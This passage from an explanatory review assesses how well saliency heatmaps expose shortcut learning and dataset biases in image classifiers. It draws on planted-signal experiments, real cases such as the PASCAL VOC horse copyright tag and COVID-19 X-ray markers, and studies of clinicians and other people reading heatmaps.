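| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the biased model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. The heatmaps did help a little: unwarned participants who saw them gave the biased model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is merely unsure about a biased model may still deploy it.

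More surprisingly, the warning did not change the median response of participants who saw heatmaps. The same paper's SSIM scores suggest that SmoothGrad highlights a known tag fairly well, so these participants either did not notice the highlighted tag or did not think it serious enough to reject the model.

However, the medians are a crude measure. In the control group, which saw no explanations, warned participants rated the biased model higher than the normal one. A one-point difference between two medians can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

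### Grad-CAM on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included Grad-CAM in their tests in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They planted a confounder in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the images that showed the condition, and in the same proportion of the test images. The confounder was either a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hid the lower part of the image.

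On an ordinary test, the biased models would have looked better than the unbiased ones. The area under the ROC curve rose with the frequency of the confounder and was almost a perfect 1 at 100 per cent.

Sun and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways, using only images whose predicted label changed when they added or removed the confounder. Confounder sensitivity is the proportion of the confounder's pixels that are among the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the map. The other score is the correlation between an image's maps with and without the confounder, which should be low for a biased model because the reason for the prediction has changed.

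The study applied five explanation methods to a ResNet-50: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which alters the image so that the model's prediction changes. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both scores, and the gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, did poorly. SHAP found the tag very well but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their version of SHAP scoring whole patches of the image at once. One patch can cover a small tag, but a long thin line crosses many patches and fills little of each. In their examples, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret.

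The coarse grid and the displacement between cells and pixels are more likely causes of Grad-CAM's poor result than gradient averaging, which can't explain it because ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling. Grad-CAM did well on the same type of network in Yang and Kim's experiment, but their pasted dogs were much larger than a hospital tag.

The study recommends SHAP for checking existing classifiers. Attri-Net can't be used for that because it explains only its own predictions, so getting its maps would require replacing the classifier with Attri-Net.

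Sun and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation highlighted the confounder about equally whether or not the training data contained it. They consider this a fault, because a model trained without the confounder should ignore it. But they scored only images in which the confounder changed the predicted label, so even the model trained on clean data was responding to it in those images, and highlighting it was not necessarily an error. The similar scores do show that Guided Backpropagation does not indicate how strongly a model was biased.

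### Rare triggers and partial biases

Dataset biases rarely affect every image of a class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case, in which only 1 in 3,000 training images contained the planted signal. They placed a patch, such as a smiley face or a green star, at a random position in each of these images and gave the image a wrong label. After training, adding a patch to a new image made the model predict the planted label 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

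They then tested 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. For images that contained a patch, they measured the correlation between each method's map and the patch's true position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, even though each patch covered about 8 per cent of the image, far more than a typical hospital tag. Denain and Steinhardt describe the same results more favourably, because most of the methods did locate the patch approximately. Both descriptions can be true, because a bright cartoon patch on a photograph has strong edges, so a map can highlight the right place without showing an inspector anything that isn't already visible in the photograph.

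The edge detector's success also shows that the task left out much of an inspector's work. Casper and colleagues gave every method an image containing the trigger, but an inspector would seldom have one when the signal is so rare.

Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, describes models trained to tell cats from dogs when 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the training cats had a watermark. It measures the share of the brightest 0.5 per cent of pixels in a squared gradient map that lies inside the watermark's area. When every training cat had a watermark, most of these pixels fell there, although the pattern was less clear in images without one. A few of the maps for those images missed the area completely, even though the model had labelled the cat a dog.

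When only half the cats had watermarks, the maps for dogs that the model mistook for cats because of a watermark still usually exposed the bias. But the model also mistook many cats without watermarks for dogs, and very few of the maps for those cats highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR takes this as a sign that saliency maps are bad at showing what is missing. It adds that the model may have used other features in those images and mislabelled the cats because it had learned to recognise cats poorly, in which case the maps were right not to highlight the corner.

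Combining saliency maps from many images can help detect rare shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* divides images into meaningful regions and summarises each region's importance across images in a table. On a synthetic dataset derived from ImageNet, these tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. The segmentation method must recognise the region containing the shortcut, so the approach suits watermarks better than blur.

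*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound by looking for concepts that recur across the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts, which none of the image studies above matched. But the test was small, and the result may not carry over to photographs.

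### Visible and diffuse signals, known and unknown

Signals are hardest to find when they have no separate location in the image. One of Google PAIR's models identified the animals by their colour, and its maps highlighted the face and body, as a good model's maps would. The article warns that such maps may do more harm than good, because they make the model appear to use sensible features. The maps may well have been faithful to the model, since the colour was on the animal.

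Medical scanners can leave signals that are even harder to see. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) selected breast MRI scans so that all the images with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all those without from 3-tesla scanners. A ResNet-50 was right 99 per cent of the time on validation images selected in the same way, but only 52 per cent on images from randomly chosen patients. A vision transformer fell from 99 to 55 per cent. In ten repetitions with different patients, test accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent.

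Won and colleagues report that people can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. They did not test heatmaps, but a heatmap seems unlikely to help. The field strength affects the whole image, so a faithful map might highlight any part of it, including the tumour. Even a viewer who knew the problem was field strength would not know what to look for.

Not every correlation had this effect. When Won and colleagues linked tumours to ethnicity instead, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 85 per cent on validation images to 72 per cent on the test images. Even a perfect correlation planted in the data is therefore not enough to infer that a model relies on it.

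The table sorts the evidence from the planted-signal experiments by type of signal and by what the viewer knew.

| Signal | Viewer knows what to look for | Viewer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and in one place, such as a tag or watermark | Several methods highlight it in images that contain it, but normal models' maps may look similar. Grad-CAM did poorly on chest X-rays. | Integrated Gradients maps of ordinary images differ measurably from those of 12 normal models, but Grad-CAM's hardly do. People who saw SmoothGrad maps were unsure. |
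| Diffuse, such as blur, colour or noise | Maps matched a blurred background poorly, and maps of a model that used colour looked normal. | A classifier trained on the maps of 140 models could detect planted noise. No study here showed that people could find such a signal. |

The large backgrounds in the birds and dogs experiment fall between the two rows. A sky covers much of the image, but anyone can tell it apart from the bird, and most of the maps included it. Whether a viewer can separate the signal from the legitimate features therefore matters more than the signal's size.

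The evidence for heatmaps is strongest in the top left cell, where the viewer suspects a visible signal and has images that contain it. In that case, she could instead remove the signal from the images and run the model again.

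## Biases found and missed in real image collections

In a real image collection, nobody knows in advance which spurious signals a model has learned. A heatmap may be the first evidence of one, or it may only help explain a failure that another test exposed. In some published cases, heatmaps contributed little or nothing.

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-known success comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on it. One was a neural network pretrained on a larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edge directions in small patches, pools these summaries over the whole image and over seven parts of it, and feeds them to a linear classifier. Both recognised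 horses about equally well, so their test scores gave no reason for suspicion.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a bias in a benchmark image collection using heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. For pictures of horses, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

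Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network was hardly affected. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

The case is convincing because the map led to the signal and a separate test confirmed it. But the signal was easy to spot, because it was printed text in a corner, away from the horse and obviously irrelevant. The researchers could also compare the maps with those of a second classifier. The case is not evidence for Grad-CAM, which needs the feature maps of a convolutional network, because the classifier used Fisher vectors and has no such maps.

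The heatmaps also helped to explain a difference in accuracy between subgroups of pictures. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) reports that both classifiers recognised horses more often in pictures with show-jumping hurdles. Both might have relied on the hurdles, but those pictures often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which could also explain the difference. Accuracy alone could not separate these explanations. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles, while the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees.

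### Clustering heatmaps across a dataset

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and an inspector may stop before reaching a revealing one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups the heatmaps for a class so that the inspector only has to look at a few from each group.

SpRAy shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small grid, 20 by 20 cells in this study, and links each one to those most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

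$$L = D - W,$$

or of a rescaled version of it. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Suppose two of four heatmaps are hot in a corner and two in the centre, and each is linked only to its twin. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If all four were linked to one another, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, and there would be only one group. Real groups are seldom completely separate, so the sign to look for is a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

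For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead, they found only one main group, so the heatmaps revealed something about the classifier that was not obvious from the images.

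The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the grid changes with the picture's shape. This suggests that the method might fail to group a watermark that appeared in a different place in every image.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by copying the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the shortcut when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

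Changing the padding confirmed the shortcut. Padding with random noise instead of copied pixels lowered the aeroplane score more than any other padding tested. Adding strips of a suitable plain colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score. The bias was weaker than the horse classifier's, because the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied SpRAy to coloured digits and to ImageNet. The digit heatmaps split clearly into groups for models that had learned a planted colour signal. For ImageNet, the paper scored each class by how well its heatmaps separated into groups. A high score only makes a class a candidate for inspection, since a model may have several legitimate ways of recognising the same object.

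### COVID-19 classifiers and X-ray markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) questioned these results because the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and those without it came from another. A network could therefore use any difference between the sources to predict the label.

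Similar networks were trained on 408 COVID-19-positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and a much larger set of negative images from a single American hospital. They lost about half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original data gave a similar loss. Using simpler networks did not improve the results, and neither did counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 that a radiologist could see.

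The external test exposed the problem, and the heatmaps then suggested causes. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers, the letters marking the patient's left or right side. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

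DeGrave and colleagues favoured methods like Expected Gradients partly because they provably assign importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems also apply to Expected Gradients, so highlighting a marker does not establish how the model's output would change if the marker changed.

The researchers therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the predicted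 odds by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the network could rely on these features but not how often it did.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One makes negative X-rays look positive, the other does the reverse, and each must be able to undo the other's changes. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Because the generators learn how the two collections differ, and a classifier may not use all of those differences, the researchers gave the altered images to their classifiers. The classifiers reliably switched their predictions, so the changes together were enough to determine the label, but this test doesn't show which of them mattered.

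DeGrave and colleagues also found some of the same differences more simply, without any model, by averaging all the X-rays from each source. The averaged images visibly differed in their markers and the brightness of their borders. The heatmaps added evidence that the networks used these differences.

Heatmaps can also help detect shortcuts that an external test misses. If two hospitals' data share a shortcut, a model that uses it will pass a test at either hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both collections, so some of the networks' performance on the external test may also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected signs of the disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

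They link the markers to an earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018), which found that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

### Recognising race from medical images

Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models were less accurate for some racial groups, although radiologists generally believe that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). On X-rays, including those from other hospitals, the networks had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing.

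Heatmaps did not reveal how the networks predicted race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The highlighted regions may have contained some of the information, but other parts of the image contained it too. Covering any one cell of a 3 by 3 grid made little difference. In most cases, a single cell was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, so a faithful map of such a network could highlight almost any part of the image.

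The researchers had no more success with other explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body type with only 0.65. The networks still predicted race after the researchers filtered the X-rays so heavily that no anatomy was visible, and after training on images from a single machine or hospital location.

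These networks were meant to predict race, so they don't show heatmaps missing a bias in a diagnostic model. The preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to that question. It took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. The network's internal features therefore contained information about race, but its original final layer may not have used it. To show that the diagnosis relied on that information, researchers would have to change it in an image and leave the disease unchanged, which is difficult when nobody knows what the information consists of.

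The result may not apply to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate for race and did not generalise well to another institution. The paper suggests they inferred race from known confounders that vary between racial groups.

### Diet and drinking habits from knee X-rays

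Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024, *Scientific Reports*) trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The task should have been impossible, so any success had to come from something other than a direct sign of diet.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the networks predicted with moderate accuracy who avoided refried beans, and describes the accompanying saliency maps as spurious. An inspector might not have recognised that the maps were spurious in an ordinary audit, because she might accept a highlighted patch of bone as an explanation for arthritis, even though she would dismiss the same patch as an explanation for a patient's diet.

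InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports that models that analyze X-rays often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinical site. The researchers had little success removing these biases, because the models learned other hidden patterns. Healthcare in Europe reports that a network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), recommends preparing X-rays carefully, but this may not be enough when so many shortcuts are available.

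### Camera and compression traces

Some shortcuts come from how a photograph was taken or saved. Vision encoders are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Earlier work found that they respond to JPEG compression, resizing and the type of camera, which leave traces that people can hardly see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why encoders respond to these traces.

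They attribute this to a correlation between the traces and the content of the images. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can therefore use traces of the camera settings as a clue to the subject.

One experiment measured the effect of compression by classifying each test image using the labels of the images its encoder rated most similar. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. The other condition reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points, and by 4.2 points in the same test with resizing, so the encoder relied modestly on both.

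Stojnić and colleagues then strengthened the correlation by giving each ImageNet class its own compression setting and applying it to a growing share of the images. The networks became more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test images, but more accurate on test images with the same planted correlation. Sun and colleagues' biased X-ray classifiers had shown the same kind of gain.

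The study did not use heatmaps, so it is not evidence that they failed. Heatmaps would probably not have helped, though, because compression affects the whole image, as the scanner's field strength did in Won and colleagues' experiment.

### Local and spread-out signals

Heatmaps helped most when the signal was in a specific part of the image and a viewer could name it, such as a copyright tag or a laterality marker. They helped less, or nobody used them, when the signal was spread over the image. The experiments with planted tags and blur are consistent with this pattern, but the real cases are few and differ in many other ways, including the attribution method.

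People can miss a bias even when its cue has a definite place in the image. The padding around the aeroplanes was at the edge of the image, yet the researchers overlooked it until they clustered the maps, perhaps because a strip of blue next to a blue sky does not look like an artefact. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. The drain is easy to see, but a viewer without medical training might take it for a sensible clue, while a doctor would realise that the model was recognising patients who had already been treated.

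A spurious signal can also lie in the same place as the legitimate feature. *Mask of Truth* tested classifiers on medical images with different parts masked and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of any in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. SHAP maps could not rule out a shortcut in the eye photographs, since the model may have used the wrong feature in the correct region.

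The same data may contain both kinds of signal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to a single type of shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. If heatmaps exposed a marker in data like COVIDx, an inspector might remove it and believe the problem solved, while the model kept using sharpness.

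### Why published cases do not give a detection rate

Cases like these cannot show how often heatmaps find a bias, because biases that nobody finds are never published. Suppose that, of 100 biased models, heatmaps expose the bias in 20, other methods expose it in 10 more, and nobody notices it in the remaining 70. If researchers publish every discovery, heatmaps will account for two thirds of the 30 published cases, although they worked for only a fifth of the models. The published record would look the same if only 30 models had been biased.

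The same selection could exaggerate the pattern of local and spread-out signals. If heatmaps can reveal only local signals, every bias found with them will be local, no matter how common spread-out biases are.

False alarms are also likely to go unreported, because a researcher who finds that the model ignores a highlighted corner has little to publish. Selection can bias the evidence against heatmaps too, since Hill and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no legitimate answer, and Gichoya and colleagues chose an attribute that experts cannot see.

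*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024, but even a complete collection of published papers would leave out the biases that nobody found.

The aeroplane padding is a rare documented miss, because Lapuschkin and colleagues first read the heatmaps by hand and only later found the shortcut by clustering them. The total number of shortcuts in that network is unknown, so the case can't give a detection rate. To estimate one, researchers would have to choose a set of real models before anyone had inspected them, have people read the heatmaps, and separately search for shortcuts by editing images and testing on outside data. The estimate would probably still be too high, because the separate search would also miss some of the spread-out signals. Planting known signals avoids this problem, but the rate then applies only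 to the kinds of signal the experimenters planted.

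## Whether people spot biased models from heatmaps

The researchers who found the copyright tag and the COVID-19 markers were specialists looking for faults. Most people who see a heatmap have another task, such as diagnosing a patient. Studies of people reading heatmaps test whether viewers recognise the highlighted feature as illegitimate, which is the last of the four conditions for seeing a bias.

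### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In a study published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states could spot biased models from heatmaps. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians took an online survey about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they read the symptoms and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

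The Hospitalist reports that the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Each clinician met one of three biases, according to the trial registration in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The biased model always rated one disease as highly likely in a certain group:

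- pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over;
- heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- COPD in patients whose X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The researchers intended the heatmaps to reveal the models' bias. An example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* highlights the patient's bones and not the lungs. The researchers had trained the model behind it to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. A clinician only needed to recognize that the bones were no evidence of pneumonia, without working out that they revealed age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the predictions.

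AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy (%) | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73 | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9 | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | 77.4 | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7 | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | 63.9 | −9.1 |

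With heatmaps, clinicians regained about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost to the biased predictions. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement was 2.3 percentage points and not statistically significant. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heatmaps when the model was sound. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to recognise the bias, the improvement should have been much larger for the biased model than for the sound one.

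Without heatmaps, most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect when the models always erred towards disease. Adding heatmaps did little to prevent these false diagnoses.

Of the participants, 66.7 per cent did not know that AI models could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics. Each participant also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice, for example, that all the patients were over 80.

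The study measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed the strange maps. Some may have noticed them and followed the prediction anyway, like the participants in the birds and dogs experiment who recommended a biased model for sale. The clinicians were younger than average, and an online survey differs from work on a ward. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the maps better.

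### Choosing the better of two networks

The original Grad-CAM paper reported a more encouraging result. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and asked which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on photographs from PASCAL VOC, against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge by the predictions.

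The scale ran from 2, if VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable, to −2, if AlexNet did. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their maps could help people trust the model that generalises better.

The score for Guided Backpropagation makes this conclusion doubtful. Its maps barely changed in the later randomisation tests, so they probably showed the workers little about what either network had learned. The workers may have preferred the look of VGG-16's maps. AlexNet's first layer has much larger filters that move four pixels at a time, which could make its maps rougher regardless of training. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so its score may reflect the same preference.

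The task also differs from finding a biased model, because a bias can raise a model's test scores, as it did for Sun and colleagues' X-ray classifiers. Both networks in a pair could rely on the same spurious signal, and one would still get the better rating.

Comparing two models is easier than judging one, even with equally informative maps. Suppose a viewer's suspicion of a map varies from image to image along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and is 1 point higher on average for a biased model than for a sound one. If she sees one map from each and picks the model whose map makes her less suspicious, she will choose the sound one 76 per cent of the time. If she sees a single map, she has to decide how much suspicion justifies rejecting the model. A cautious viewer who rejects a model only when her suspicion is at least 2 points above the average for sound models will reject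 just 16 per cent of biased ones. The clinicians in the JAMA study had to judge a single model, as does anyone auditing one.

### Predicting what a model will do

Asking people to predict a model's output tests their understanding of it more directly than asking them to rate their trust in it. For example, someone who has realised that a classifier identifies wolves by snow will expect it to call a husky in the snow a wolf.

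*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this approach with 1,150 online participants. Participants first studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. A method's usefulness score is its participants' accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw heatmaps, combined over three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped. One group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the image and contained no information about the model.

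The study had three tasks. In one, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it classified leaves in a way non-experts would find hard to work out. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
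| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky result is the best evidence that heatmaps can help people discover a bias. Participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for those who had seen no maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the experiment, points out that anyone relying on prior knowledge of the animals would predict this model badly. The maps therefore helped participants set their expectations aside.

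The conditions were favourable, though. The background was large and easy to tell apart from the animal, and participants only had to learn how the model behaved. The classifier was InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), one of the networks in which Grad-CAM's averaging should do no harm. The experiment had no unbiased model, so it can't show how often the same viewers would have seen a bias that wasn't there.

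On ImageNet, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted when maps would be useful to people. The maps' visual complexity was a better predictor.

Saliency maps helped people much less with a more ordinary classifier. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and whether the network had classified each one correctly. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those training images, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

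Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, and those without were right 55.1 per cent of the time. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Someone who always answered that the network would report the animal would have been right on 10 of the 14, because the set included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

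Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the cases in which it recognised an animal, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the animals it missed. A bias becomes harmful when it causes mistakes, so an inspector most needs to predict these cases.

The maps also changed which features participants thought the network used. Of the features named by participants with maps, 83.9 per cent were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or ears. The figure was 54.6 per cent for participants without maps, who mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole image, such as contrast. A heatmap could therefore make a viewer less likely to suspect a diffuse signal like blur.

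### Following the prediction whatever the map shows

In everyday use, a heatmap usually comes with a prediction, and people may pay attention only to the prediction. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Three groups saw the same accurate model's predictions with different maps. One group saw that model's own Integrated Gradients maps, which mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a model that had learned a planted link between age and the brightness of the background. The third saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

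| Shown to participants | Average error (years) | How reasonable the map seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the biased model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions made people more accurate, but the kind of map made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the predictions. The study had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference in error. One participant noticed that the model had done badly at finding the face, but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

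That was reasonable in this experiment, where the predictions came from an accurate model and ignoring a strange map did little harm. But in the JAMA study, clinicians who ignored the map were left with a misleading prediction. In both studies, a visibly bad map did little to reduce people's reliance on the prediction.

Other studies measured whether maps help people classify images with a model's assistance. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. People working with the model and its maps were worse at telling dog breeds apart than the model alone.

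*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from looking at the scans again, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in order.

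In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. The maps likely helped because they showed radiologists where to check for a suspected lesion. Such checks help catch individual errors, but not a systematic bias in a model that is often right for the wrong reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, which cites the study, acknowledges that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations.

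### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not use heatmaps, but if a confident suggestion can lead radiologists to disregard their own reading of an image, it can probably also lead them to disregard a heatmap that highlights the wrong region.

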